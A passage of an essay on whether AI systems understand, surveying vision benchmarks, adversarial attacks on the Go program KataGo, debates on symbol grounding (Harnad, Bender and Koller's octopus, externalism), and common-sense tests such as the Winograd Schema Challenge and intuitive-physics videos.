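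Not every benchmark has this flaw. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA's score on yes-or-no questions fell from 94% to 50%, the level expected from guessing, when the image was removed. The open models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) lost between 34 and 61 percentage points even on the easiest version of the questions. Researchers therefore have to check each benchmark to know whether its scores reflect vision.

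### Simple questions about shape and position

Questions about plain shapes are harder to answer by guessing from the text, and in 2024 several leading models did badly on them. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reproduces an example in which GPT-4o wrongly answered that two circles overlapped. Guo, Huang and colleagues found in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) that models could reliably count shapes of one kind but often failed when a picture mixed triangles and circles.

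*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) contains 388 questions that test skills children develop early, such as following a line through a tangle or finding the shadow that matches an object. Adults answered 94.1% of them correctly, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 49.7% correctly. In a pilot study, the model did worse than six-year-olds. It scored far higher on benchmarks that require a university education.

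The gap was wider still in *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026), which uses pictures that nobody could summarise in a sentence, so a solver has to keep looking back at them. One task is to trace a rope through all its crossings and list the labels along the way. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, with zero on eleven of the seventeen kinds of task, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Models that could write and run their own image-processing code scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, but they often failed to detect when the code had gone wrong.

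The test has only 85 questions, and Zhang and colleagues chose tasks they expected to be hard for models, but a gap of 85 points isn't due to chance. It is harder to say what the models lack. They convert a picture into a fixed set of numbers before they start to reason, whereas people move their eyes to whatever they need to check next. The Santa Fe workshop listed active perception among the features that go along with understanding, and these results suggest that current models have little of it. But a short-sighted person who can't trace the rope without her glasses still understands what a rope is. Bad eyesight could explain many of the wrong answers, but not why a model answers at all when it can't make out the picture, since a short-sighted person would usually say she couldn't see.

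### Changing the game

In the Atari video game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. In one of the studies that Mitchell cites, Ken Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained a deep-learning program on Breakout and then moved the paddle slightly higher. A person would hardly notice the change, but the program's average score dropped close to zero. Kansky and colleagues had also built a program that learned rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a paddle. It played about as well with the higher paddle as with the original one, although, unlike the deep-learning program, it was told where the objects were.

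The deep-learning program had learned which movements to make for screens like those in its training, and nothing rewarded it for learning more. Developers can reduce this kind of failure by varying the game during training. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues found that programs performed better on new levels of a platform game after training on thousands of different levels.

People are brittle too, but to different changes. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple game so that ladders, spikes and enemies no longer looked like what they were. The rules stayed the same, but the time people took to finish rose from about two minutes to more than twenty. Players of the original had relied on knowing what ladders are for, much as Ulam said people do when they see a key. Moving the paddle higher leaves that knowledge intact, which is why it affects a person much less than it affected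 the program.

Such programs can be dismissed as early ones that had learned a single screen. ARC-AGI-3, covered in the section on abstraction and analogy, tests newer models on game-like tasks they haven't seen before. KataGo is a harder case for anyone who thinks only weak systems are brittle, because it plays Go better than any human.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Their first attack exploited a technicality in the scoring rules, and some Go players objected that this wasn't really winning. A later attack won without it in more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacking program let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring from the outside.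 KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late to save it.

The attacking program was a poor Go player that even amateurs could beat, which makes KataGo's loss to it more striking than an ordinary defeat.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the attack by studying the attacking program's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacking program had not trained against. The weakness was therefore a pattern in Go that a person could see and explain, unlike the invisible changes to the panda image.

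KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others, one that repeatedly trained KataGo against new attackers and one that used a different kind of network. They found new attacks that beat all three, winning 78% to 91% of games. The defences helped against the attacks they were built for, but not against variations on them.

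A human champion might also fall for the ring once, but would then work out what had happened and watch for it in the next game. KataGo's weights don't change between games, so it can lose to the same plan fourteen times. What looks like a failure to understand Go is therefore partly an inability to learn from experience during play.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

KataGo uses the same basic method as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023, with a journal version in 2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that chess players didn't already have. They compared its internal activity along the lines of play it chose with its activity along lines it rejected. They then searched for directions in that activity that separated the two, and treated each direction as a candidate concept.

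Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if it passed two further tests. First, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to learn it from example positions and then choose better moves in new positions of the same kind. Second, the concept had to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four leading grandmasters then tried chess puzzles based on these concepts, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles.

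The experiment had only four players and no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The grandmasters may also have supplied much of the meaning themselves, since AlphaZero gave them moves without explanations. But a list of stored positions would not have helped a weaker program with new positions. AlphaZero seems to have had something general enough to teach, which is more than Mitchell credited game-playing programs with. To count as a concept in Mitchell and Krakauer's sense, it would have to include knowledge of causes, which the experiment didn't test.

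### What brittleness shows

Visual illusions are a good reason not to treat every odd error as evidence of a lack of understanding. In one illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. People keep seeing the difference after they have measured the lines, but nobody concludes that they don't understand length. The illusion shows how human vision works, and the altered panda, by itself, similarly shows mainly that networks work differently from people. The human case is reassuring because a person can measure the lines and reject what she sees. The models that missed the failures of their own image-processing code were bad at this kind of correction.

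KataGo's losses fit better with a limit of scope. Under Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, whether a system understands Go depends partly on how likely each position is to come up. The ring almost never comes up in games between good players, so KataGo could qualify as understanding Go as people normally play it, but not Go against an opponent who aims for the ring. Anyone who relies on such a system needs to know whether people will try to exploit its weaknesses. A player who uses KataGo to study openings has little to fear from the ring, but a bank that uses a network to detect forged documents faces forgers who will look for a similar weakness.

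The easiest way to show that a system lacks understanding is to reverse Mitchell's experiments. She cites systems whose answers changed although the meaning stayed the same. Asadi and colleagues removed the X-rays, and the text-only model still gave correct answers. An understanding of X-rays can't explain answers that don't depend on them, whereas a wrong answer about a real X-ray could have many causes, including poor vision. The same test can also count in a system's favour, as when GPT-5.1 answered two-thirds of the MMMU-Pro questions that none of the three models could answer without the picture.

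## Whether words can have meaning without contact with the world

The text-only model that beat radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark had learned how people write about X-rays but had never processed an X-ray image. Some researchers think any model trained only on text is in the same position with everything it mentions, including keys, kidneys and the colour red. Such a model lacks grounding, the connection between a symbol and what it stands for in the world.

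### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. She looks up a word, finds a string of other characters, looks those up, and never finds out what any of them means. Harnad thought the task would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless if she already spoke another language, because codebreakers have used their own language and their knowledge of the world to decipher ancient scripts. He thought it would be impossible if Chinese were to be her first language, and added in a footnote that all of Chinese literature would help her no more than the dictionary.

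That footnote describes an LLM's training data fairly well, although Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. His solution was to tie some words to the senses. Suppose a system has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight and has names for both. It can then learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes", and could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one. Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn to recognise the horses. In this scheme, most words can be learned from other words, as long as some are tied directly to the senses.

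Harnad thought some programs, such as an automated dictionary, could do their jobs without grounding. But he thought the lack of grounding explained some errors that people don't make. For example, a program can describe a scene sensibly yet lack the information that a phone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Twenty-eight years later, Mitchell drew a similar conclusion from odd errors.

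### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied Harnad's problem to language models. They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation, *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*. This is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker could use the expression to get across. Understanding means working out *i* from *e*. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window, which is not a piece of language. The argument is short:

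1. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
2. Training data that contain only form don't provide enough information to learn this relation.
3. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this question with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

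As long as A only chats about her day, she doesn't notice that O is posing as B. Then she invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he sends a reply that B often used: "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she means, and A would find him out if she survived long enough.

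The ending of Bender and Koller's thought experiment is both a claim about meaning and a prediction about behaviour. When they gave A's plea for help to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, which counts against the prediction, but the test isn't clean because developers no longer train chatbots on text alone.

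O also had only the small talk of two people to learn from, whereas an LLM's training data are much larger and include survival manuals. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant if the missing information isn't in it. They add that people keep thinking of new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. The second point is a good objection to Block's look-up table, but a network that generalises doesn't need a stored reply for every message.

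In another example, they imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without showing it what any program does when it runs. They then ask it for a program's output, a test they admit is "patently unfair". Colleagues pointed out that public code contains unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agree that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. They count this as partial grounding.

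This concession matters more than they seem to think. Unit tests are also just text, and ordinary writing contains many rough equivalents, such as a recipe followed by complaints about how the cake turned out. Developers don't have to tell an LLM which passages are tests, because it learns to predict them along with everything else. The argument might therefore be right about pure form but not apply to the text people write.

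### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the idea that a word gets its meaning mainly from the thing it refers to. "Justice" has no obvious referent, and nothing could be a perpetual motion machine, yet both terms are meaningful. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on a particular kind of object. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, and people would still recognise them as stamps if customers paid for them and attached them to letters to get the letters delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of "postage stamp" comes largely from its connections to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery, which philosophers call a conceptual role theory of meaning.

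Ulam's view of keys fits this theory. People write a lot about how they use keys, so if he was right, a model trained on text has access to a large part of what "key" means, even though it might be unable to recognise a key on a table.

The examples of justice and perpetual motion are weaker objections to Bender and Koller than they seem. Their definition of meaning requires something outside language, but this can be a bank account or a hypothetical world in the speaker's mind. They could accept that "perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing and still say that a listener has to work out what the speaker has in mind. Piantadosi and Hill argue more convincingly that text contains evidence about people's concepts because people used those concepts to write it. They compare inferring concepts from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

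In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object that relations between concepts are not enough, because indefinitely many networks of concepts could be coherent and something has to determine which one fits our world. Similarly, an unlabeled map might show how far apart a set of towns are. Turning the map by 90 degrees would not change any of the distances, so a reader couldn't use them to work out which way is north.

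Similarity between words is also usually not enough under conceptual role theories. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that these theories traditionally require sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. By this standard, the models that correctly defined a rhyme scheme and then broke it had captured only part of the concept's role.

The word "and" should be the easiest case for the view that words can have meaning without contact with the world, since it has no referent and two simple rules describe its role in inference. "It is cold and wet" implies "it is cold", and "it is cold" and "it is wet" together imply "it is cold and wet". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even "and" means nothing when an LLM produces it, because words have literal meaning only if their user has the right kind of intentions.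 If so, more contact with the world wouldn't help unless it also gave the model such intentions.

### Colours and directions

Researchers can test whether text preserves the relations between concepts. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues did this for colour, using language models trained only on text. They compared the distances between the models' internal representations of colour words with the distances between colours in CIELAB, a system that arranges colours so that distance roughly matches how different they look to people. The two arrangements corresponded to a significant degree, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

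People blind from birth can also learn that orange is more like red than like blue, and few would say that their colour words are meaningless. But they have other senses and live among people who can see, so the comparison supports only the claim that someone can learn these relations without seeing colours.

In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a text-trained model could connect its concepts to a small world after seeing a few examples. The world was a typed grid of zeros with a single 1. For instance, the prompt showed the model grids labelled "left", and the model then had to label another grid "right", a word that had not appeared in the examples. They compared versions of GPT-2, starting at 124 million weights, with GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller models struggled, but GPT-3 learned the words it was shown and applied several that it wasn't.

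GPT-3's training data might have included similar grids, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the world, which changed every label but kept the relations between them. In another version, they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed those relations. A model that relies on the structure of the directions should succeed in the rotated world and fail in the random one, and GPT-3's results broadly fit this pattern.

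The rotated grids are a small version of the unlabelled map. GPT-3 had learned the relations between directions from text, but not which way was left, and a few examples were enough to settle that. This suggests that Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that relations leave something open, but that the missing part may be small. The order also reverses Harnad's scheme, since the model learned the relations first and got its examples afterwards. However, the "world" consisted of typed characters, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-3 could find the left side of a room.

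Bender and Koller also disagree with their critics about a result in machine translation. In 2018 Guillaume Lample and colleagues built systems that learned to translate between languages from separate texts in each, without translated examples. Their task is close to the version of the dictionary task that Harnad thought difficult but not impossible. Piantadosi and Hill cite related work as evidence that models learn conceptual roles, since it depends on the words within each language being related to one another in similar ways. Bender and Koller had already said they would conclude that translation doesn't require understanding if such systems became accurate enough.

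Pavlick thinks the dispute should depend more on results like these. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), she thinks researchers should study whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide, rather than rely on thought experiments alone. Later studies of maps and game boards inside models, covered in the section on what has been found inside them, take this approach.

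### What someone can prove about learning from form

William Merrill and colleagues tried to settle part of the question mathematically in 2021. They imagined a learner with a better source of information than raw text. It could ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always got a true answer. It had to represent each expression so that two expressions would count as equivalent if and only if they had the same meaning.

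A learner without contact with the world can represent what expressions mean if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. The learner goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and stops at the first one with the same value as the expression it is representing. In arithmetic, it would stop at the same expression for "2 + 2" and "3 + 1". But the value of *x* in a program depends on the lines around it, and so does the reference of "she" in a conversation. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some languages with this kind of dependence, no procedure can represent meaning in this way. If an expression has been true for every number the learner has tried, the learner can't tell whether it becomes false at some higher number or is true for all of them.

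The proof assumes that the learner asks a finite number of questions and must be right about every expression, even in languages chosen to be hard. People don't meet that standard for English. The result rules out a general method for learning meaning perfectly from such answers, but it doesn't show how much an LLM can learn from ordinary text.

Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen published a more encouraging proof in 2022. They showed that if writers avoid stating what readers can already infer, a perfect model of their text contains enough information to work out which sentences follow from which. For example, someone who has just written that all the keys are missing seldom adds that some of the keys are missing. Real writers repeat themselves and real models are imperfect, so this proof also describes an ideal case.

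### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept for the sake of argument that a word needs a referent to have meaning, but deny that the person using the word needs any contact with the referent. In their example, a logic student named Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. He reads a single sentence claiming that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and texts it to a friend. The claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this. But it is a false claim about Peano, so Luke's word must refer to Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. By contrast, if ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, the marks would refer to nobody.

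Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the history of the word. Luke got "Peano" from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano, and the ants didn't. This view is called externalism because it says that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the example of a person who can't tell an elm from a beech. If she points at an elm and says "beech", she is wrong, so her word must already refer to beeches. She relies on experts to tell the two trees apart.

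An LLM's training text has the same kind of history. The sentences about Peano go back to Peano, whether or not anything in the model records this. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also apply externalism to AI and argue that it is a mistake to look for reference in a system's internal computations. On this view, even a complete description of a model's weights wouldn't show what its words refer to.

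A word's history is enough only if the speaker belongs to the community that uses the word, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether an LLM does. One possible requirement is an intention to use words as the community does. They think this intention can be very simple, since a small child can use "dog" to refer to dogs without having a theory of reference. But the intention may still require consciousness or goals of some kind, which an LLM may lack.

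They end with Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, where he can exchange text with the outside world through a screen. When Izzy writes about Peano, most people would say that he refers to Peano. The example is persuasive, but perhaps partly because Izzy is human. One of his messages is "Get me out of here!", and readers naturally assume that he wants to get out.

Even if externalism applies to LLMs, it does little to show whether they understand. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. The kidney chatbot's word "kidney" could likewise refer to kidneys even if every sentence it wrote about them was wrong. Bender and Koller could also accept that a model's words refer without giving up their argument, because they claim that a model cannot *learn* the relation between words and the world. The octopus would still be unable to pick out a coconut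 even if its word "coconut" referred to coconuts.

### Images and feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what would connect a model's vectors, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words, to things in the world. Adding vision does not by itself answer this, because linking the word "horse" to a picture of a horse connects two representations, and something still has to make either of them about horses. They imagine a device called a sensorigraph that records everything its wearers see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have rich links between words, sights and movements, but like an LLM, it would have learned from other people's records without interacting with the world itself.

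One answer comes from theories of how brain states come to be about things. On this account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if selection or learning has given it the function of carrying that information. For example, certain nerve cells respond to edges in what a person sees, and evolution selected them because they do. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and a cell that fires when there is no edge is in error.

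Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some LLMs could meet these conditions, especially those trained with human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust its weights towards the answers the raters prefer. If the raters reward accuracy, training favours internal states that carry information about the world, and those states can then be wrong in the sense the theory requires. But raters may also reward confident answers that merely sound right, so a state's function depends on what the raters rewarded. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that grounded states alone would not amount to understanding.

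Current training also supplies much of what Bender and Koller said was missing. Their other unfair test was to train a model on English text and a separate set of photographs, then ask it how many dogs in a picture were jumping. Developers now train models on pictures paired with text. They also run programs that models write and use the results for further training, so these models get information about what code does. Bender and Koller accepted that a system could learn some meaning from such data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out understanding in today's leading models, although it may still apply to a model trained only on text.

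Bender remains critical of LLMs. In January 2026 she classed them as machines for generating synthetic media and described their output as only "apparently coherent text". She also objects to the ambition to build a single algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do, which she thinks has damaged both the science and society. This objection is broader than her complaint about form, and adding pictures to the training data wouldn't answer it.

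In a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, which Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51% of language researchers agreed that "some generative model trained only on text" could understand language in a non-trivial sense. This is a weak claim, since a single possible future model with some modest kind of understanding would make it true. When the survey asked about models that could also learn from sources such as images and sensors, 67% agreed. About a sixth of respondents therefore seem to have thought that the kind of data made the difference. The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

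### Bodies

The philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun doubt that any amount of text would be enough for deep understanding. In a 2022 essay quoted by Mitchell and Krakauer, they write that systems trained on language alone are "doomed to a shallow understanding". They argue that much of what people know was never in words, which is why furniture companies print drawings instead of written instructions.

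In TheWrap's *This Professor Has a Path Toward Human-Level AI. It Isn’t LLMs*, Deepak Pathak, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly thinks that a model could train on every physics textbook and still be unable to visualise what happens when someone drops a ball. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* points out that two people can play Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can wash dishes that way.

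These are good reasons to think that a text-trained model would make a poor robot, but weaker reasons to think that it doesn't understand the word "dishes". A person paralysed from birth has never washed a plate, but can understand the word, explain why greasy pans need hot water and notice when someone else has washed them badly. She still has senses, so her case is better evidence that understanding doesn't require movement than that it doesn't require perception. The word "tickle" is a harder case, because knowing what a tickle feels like seems to be part of understanding the word, and a text-trained model has never felt one.

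Riley (2026) reports in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* that Mitchell is "agnostic" about whether intelligence requires a body, but thinks that having one makes learning more efficient. The research on children that Bender and Koller cite fits the weaker claim about efficiency. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned the name of an object from someone who was attending to it with them, but not from someone who said the name from behind a screen. Bender and Koller conclude that machines shouldn't be expected to learn meaning from form alone either. But an LLM can make up for a less efficient way of learning by training on far more words than any child will ever hear.

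## Common sense

An LLM may train on any amount of text, but the writers of that text left out most of what they expected every reader to know. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "I went to the hospital but they sent me home." Readers know that "they" means the hospital's staff, although the sentence doesn't mention them.

Common sense consists of intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and knowledge of ordinary situations, such as a visit to a hospital or a restaurant. Intuitive physics includes knowing that a cup falls when someone lets go of it. Intuitive psychology covers what people want, believe and are likely to do. Kocijan and colleagues quote a children's book in which Mama sits down beside Sarah, and then "she stroked her hair and let the child weep". To work out whose hair it is, a reader has to know that parents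 comfort crying children.

Mitchell thinks people rely on common-sense knowledge to understand any situation. If she is right, a system without it can only guess most of what a sentence conveys, or rely on statistical clues that happen to give the same answer as understanding would.

### What infants seem to know

Some developmental psychologists, notably Elizabeth Spelke at Harvard, argue that infants start with "core knowledge", a small set of notions about objects, agents and number, and that children build on it as they learn common sense.

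Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) describes the method, which assumes that infants look longer at events that violate their expectations. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the hidden box stood than when it stopped at the box. In 1992 Karen Wynn hid one doll behind a screen, then put a second behind it while the infants watched. Five-month-olds looked longer if the screen dropped to reveal only one doll. In 1998 Amanda Woodward had infants watch a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. Six-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other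 toy than when it reached to the new place for the same toy, as if they had expected the person to want the same toy.

Longer looking can have simpler explanations. For example, infants may look longer at a screen that swings all the way over because it moves more than one that stops. Psychologists have argued for decades about how well the experiments rule this out. Five-month-olds have also had time since birth to learn from experience. Mitchell writes that how core knowledge emerges in early life is still a largely open question. The answer matters to AI developers because a machine might also be able to learn what infants learn quickly from experience.

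### Writing common sense down

The first serious proposal for a machine with common sense came from John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), he proposed storing everyday facts as sentences of logic and letting a program derive what follows from them. He said that a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows. In his main example, the program has a few facts and a goal:

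- at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home)
- want(at(I, airport))

Given general rules about when people can walk and when they can drive, the program should conclude that he must walk to the car and then drive to the airport.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel doubted that anyone could supply enough facts. In 1960 he argued that no program could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child's toy box, because the translator has to know the sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens. Such a program would need a universal encyclopedia, which he dismissed as a fantasy. Mitchell used the example of a pig in a pen to make the same point 58 years later.

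In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write that encyclopedia. His team entered common sense by hand into a knowledge base called Cyc, as rules such as "plants eventually die" and "trees are plants", from which Cyc could infer that trees eventually die. Lenat told a story about a missing rule. Cyc had been given the rule that people have no electrical parts, and when it was told that Fred was shaving with an electric razor, it asked whether Fred was still a person. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had about 24 million rules and had taken more than 1,000 person-years, but it still could not hold an ordinary conversation.

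DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tried two other approaches in its Machine Common Sense programme, announced in 2018. One group was to build systems that learn about objects, places and agents as infants do, and to test them against what children can do by 18 months. Another group was to build a system that learned from the web and answered questions about everyday life. Researchers still test common sense with both physical scenes and text questions.

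### One word that flips the answer

The best-known text test is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test. It consists of pairs of sentences like this one:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The grammar is identical, so the reader seems to need to know that a thing won't fit in a container if the thing is too large or the container is too small.

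The pairing was meant to block shortcuts. A program gets one sentence of each pair, chosen at random. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as "pick the nearest noun", will give the same answer to both versions and be right half the time. Levesque also excluded pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away. This rules out "The women stopped taking the pills because they were carcinogenic", because women can't be carcinogenic. It also rules out a sentence about whether a racing car or a school bus was going fast, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

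The test looked very hard for several years. At the only competition, in 2016, six programs attempted 60 similar problems, and the best scored 58%. Between May and November 2019, language models improved from 72.5% to 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences. People had scored 92.1% on about half of that set.

Some of the sentences broke Levesque's rules. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 sentences like this. These sentences alone can't explain the scores, because a model that got all 37 right would still have needed 209 of the other 236, or 89%, to reach 90.1% overall.

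Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected there were subtler clues that no person would notice. For their own test, WinoGrande, they paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then filtered them with an algorithm. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and many simple classifiers predicted the answer from those numbers alone. If more than three-quarters of the classifiers were right, the item probably contained a statistical clue and became a candidate for removal. Just over 12,000 items remained. The model that scored 90.1% on the original sentences scored 79.1% on these, while people scored 94%. This gap suggests that the original set had been easier for machines in ways that made no difference to people.

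The filter also weakened the original protection against shortcuts, which was that sentences came in pairs. It often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, and Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the surviving sentences had lost their twin. Some of the others were flawed, such as one saying that a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tablecloths "were square". By 2021 a model called UNICORN had nevertheless reached 91.3% on WinoGrande.

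Two of the challenge's creators, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, co-wrote the 2022 paper on its defeat. They and their colleagues concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They wrote that they had wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine must do so too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques". Kocijan and colleagues also report that models which picked the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for it.

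Their view that common sense remained unsolved relied partly on mistakes made by models that are now out of date, such as GPT-3. Their point about evidence is less dated. A model might use the fact that large things don't fit into small ones to interpret a pronoun, but not use it anywhere else. They also illustrate well why the logical approach struggled. One reasoning program solved 84.2% of the schemas when people translated the sentences into logic and supplied the relevant facts, but fewer than half when software did both.

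### Videos of impossible events

According to *BrainBench* (2026), leading LLMs are also close to human performance on most of the older text tests of common sense, including PIQA, which asks practical questions such as how best to cut a piece of glass. Video tests of intuitive physics have remained difficult for longer.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts the infant experiments for machines. Its computer-generated videos test whether a system expects objects to continue existing when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, sometimes with a brick in the way. The ball can roll straight on if the path is clear but not if the brick is there, so a system can't succeed by looking only at how the ball moves.

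Chatbots had to judge whether each video was plausible. For models that predict video, Bordes and colleagues measured "surprise" as the difference between the model's prediction and what came next. People were right 96.4% of the time. The best system, Meta's video model V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6%, where guessing would score 50%. An earlier version of V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys test from 2018, which used simpler scenes, but 53.8% on the new one.

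That collapse is good evidence that the 98.3% score on the first test was misleading. It is weaker evidence that the models lack intuitive physics, because the new test also requires good short-term memory. The camera often turns away from an object and back, and some of the video models can take in only 16 frames at once. The systems are also old by now. Even the newest, such as V-JEPA 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from the first half of 2025.

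On another test, Physion, V-JEPA 2 is nearly as accurate as people. A viewer sees the first second and a half of a video and predicts whether two objects will touch. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that V-JEPA 2 scored 73.2% after training on about 8,000 labelled examples, while people scored 74.2%. The gaps were larger for some types of scene. People were better at predicting rolling and sliding objects (88% against 76%) and falling dominoes (69% against 58%), while the model was better at scenes with linked objects (76% against 64%).

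The majority verdict of the people differed from that of eight trained versions of the model on 26.4% of the videos, while the verdicts of two random halves of the human group differed on only 4.8%. Li and colleagues infer that the model relies more on statistical patterns in the scene than on imagining what happens next. This is plausible, but people and the model seem to find some of the same scenes hard, since they would have disagreed on about 39% of the videos if their errors were unrelated.

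The newest results suggest that the answer depends heavily on the kind of system. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven video generators pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite futures, such as a box that extends just far enough over a table edge to fall and one that doesn't. A generator passed if it produced the right outcome for both pictures, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best generator scored 18.3%. The generators did worse than chance because they usually showed the same outcome for both pictures. When Luo and colleagues included the right outcome in the prompt, the best score rose to 73.7%, so the generators had more trouble predicting the event than drawing it.

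Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which answered in words instead of generating a video, was right on both pictures in 87.3% of the pairs based on real scenes, compared with 31.3% for the best video generator. In a separate test with simulated scenes very close to the tipping point, it was right only 38% of the time. Once it could write code to measure the picture, it made three errors in 480 simulated scenes. Its errors therefore seem to have come more from misperceiving where the box was than from lacking common sense about what makes a box fall.

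A similar doubt applies to *PhysCount* (2026), which tests whether models count physical objects or mere appearances. On one of its measures, five people averaged 97.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8. A model could score low because it doesn't distinguish objects from appearances, or because it is bad at counting, a problem Guo and colleagues found with simple shapes.

### Walking to the car wash

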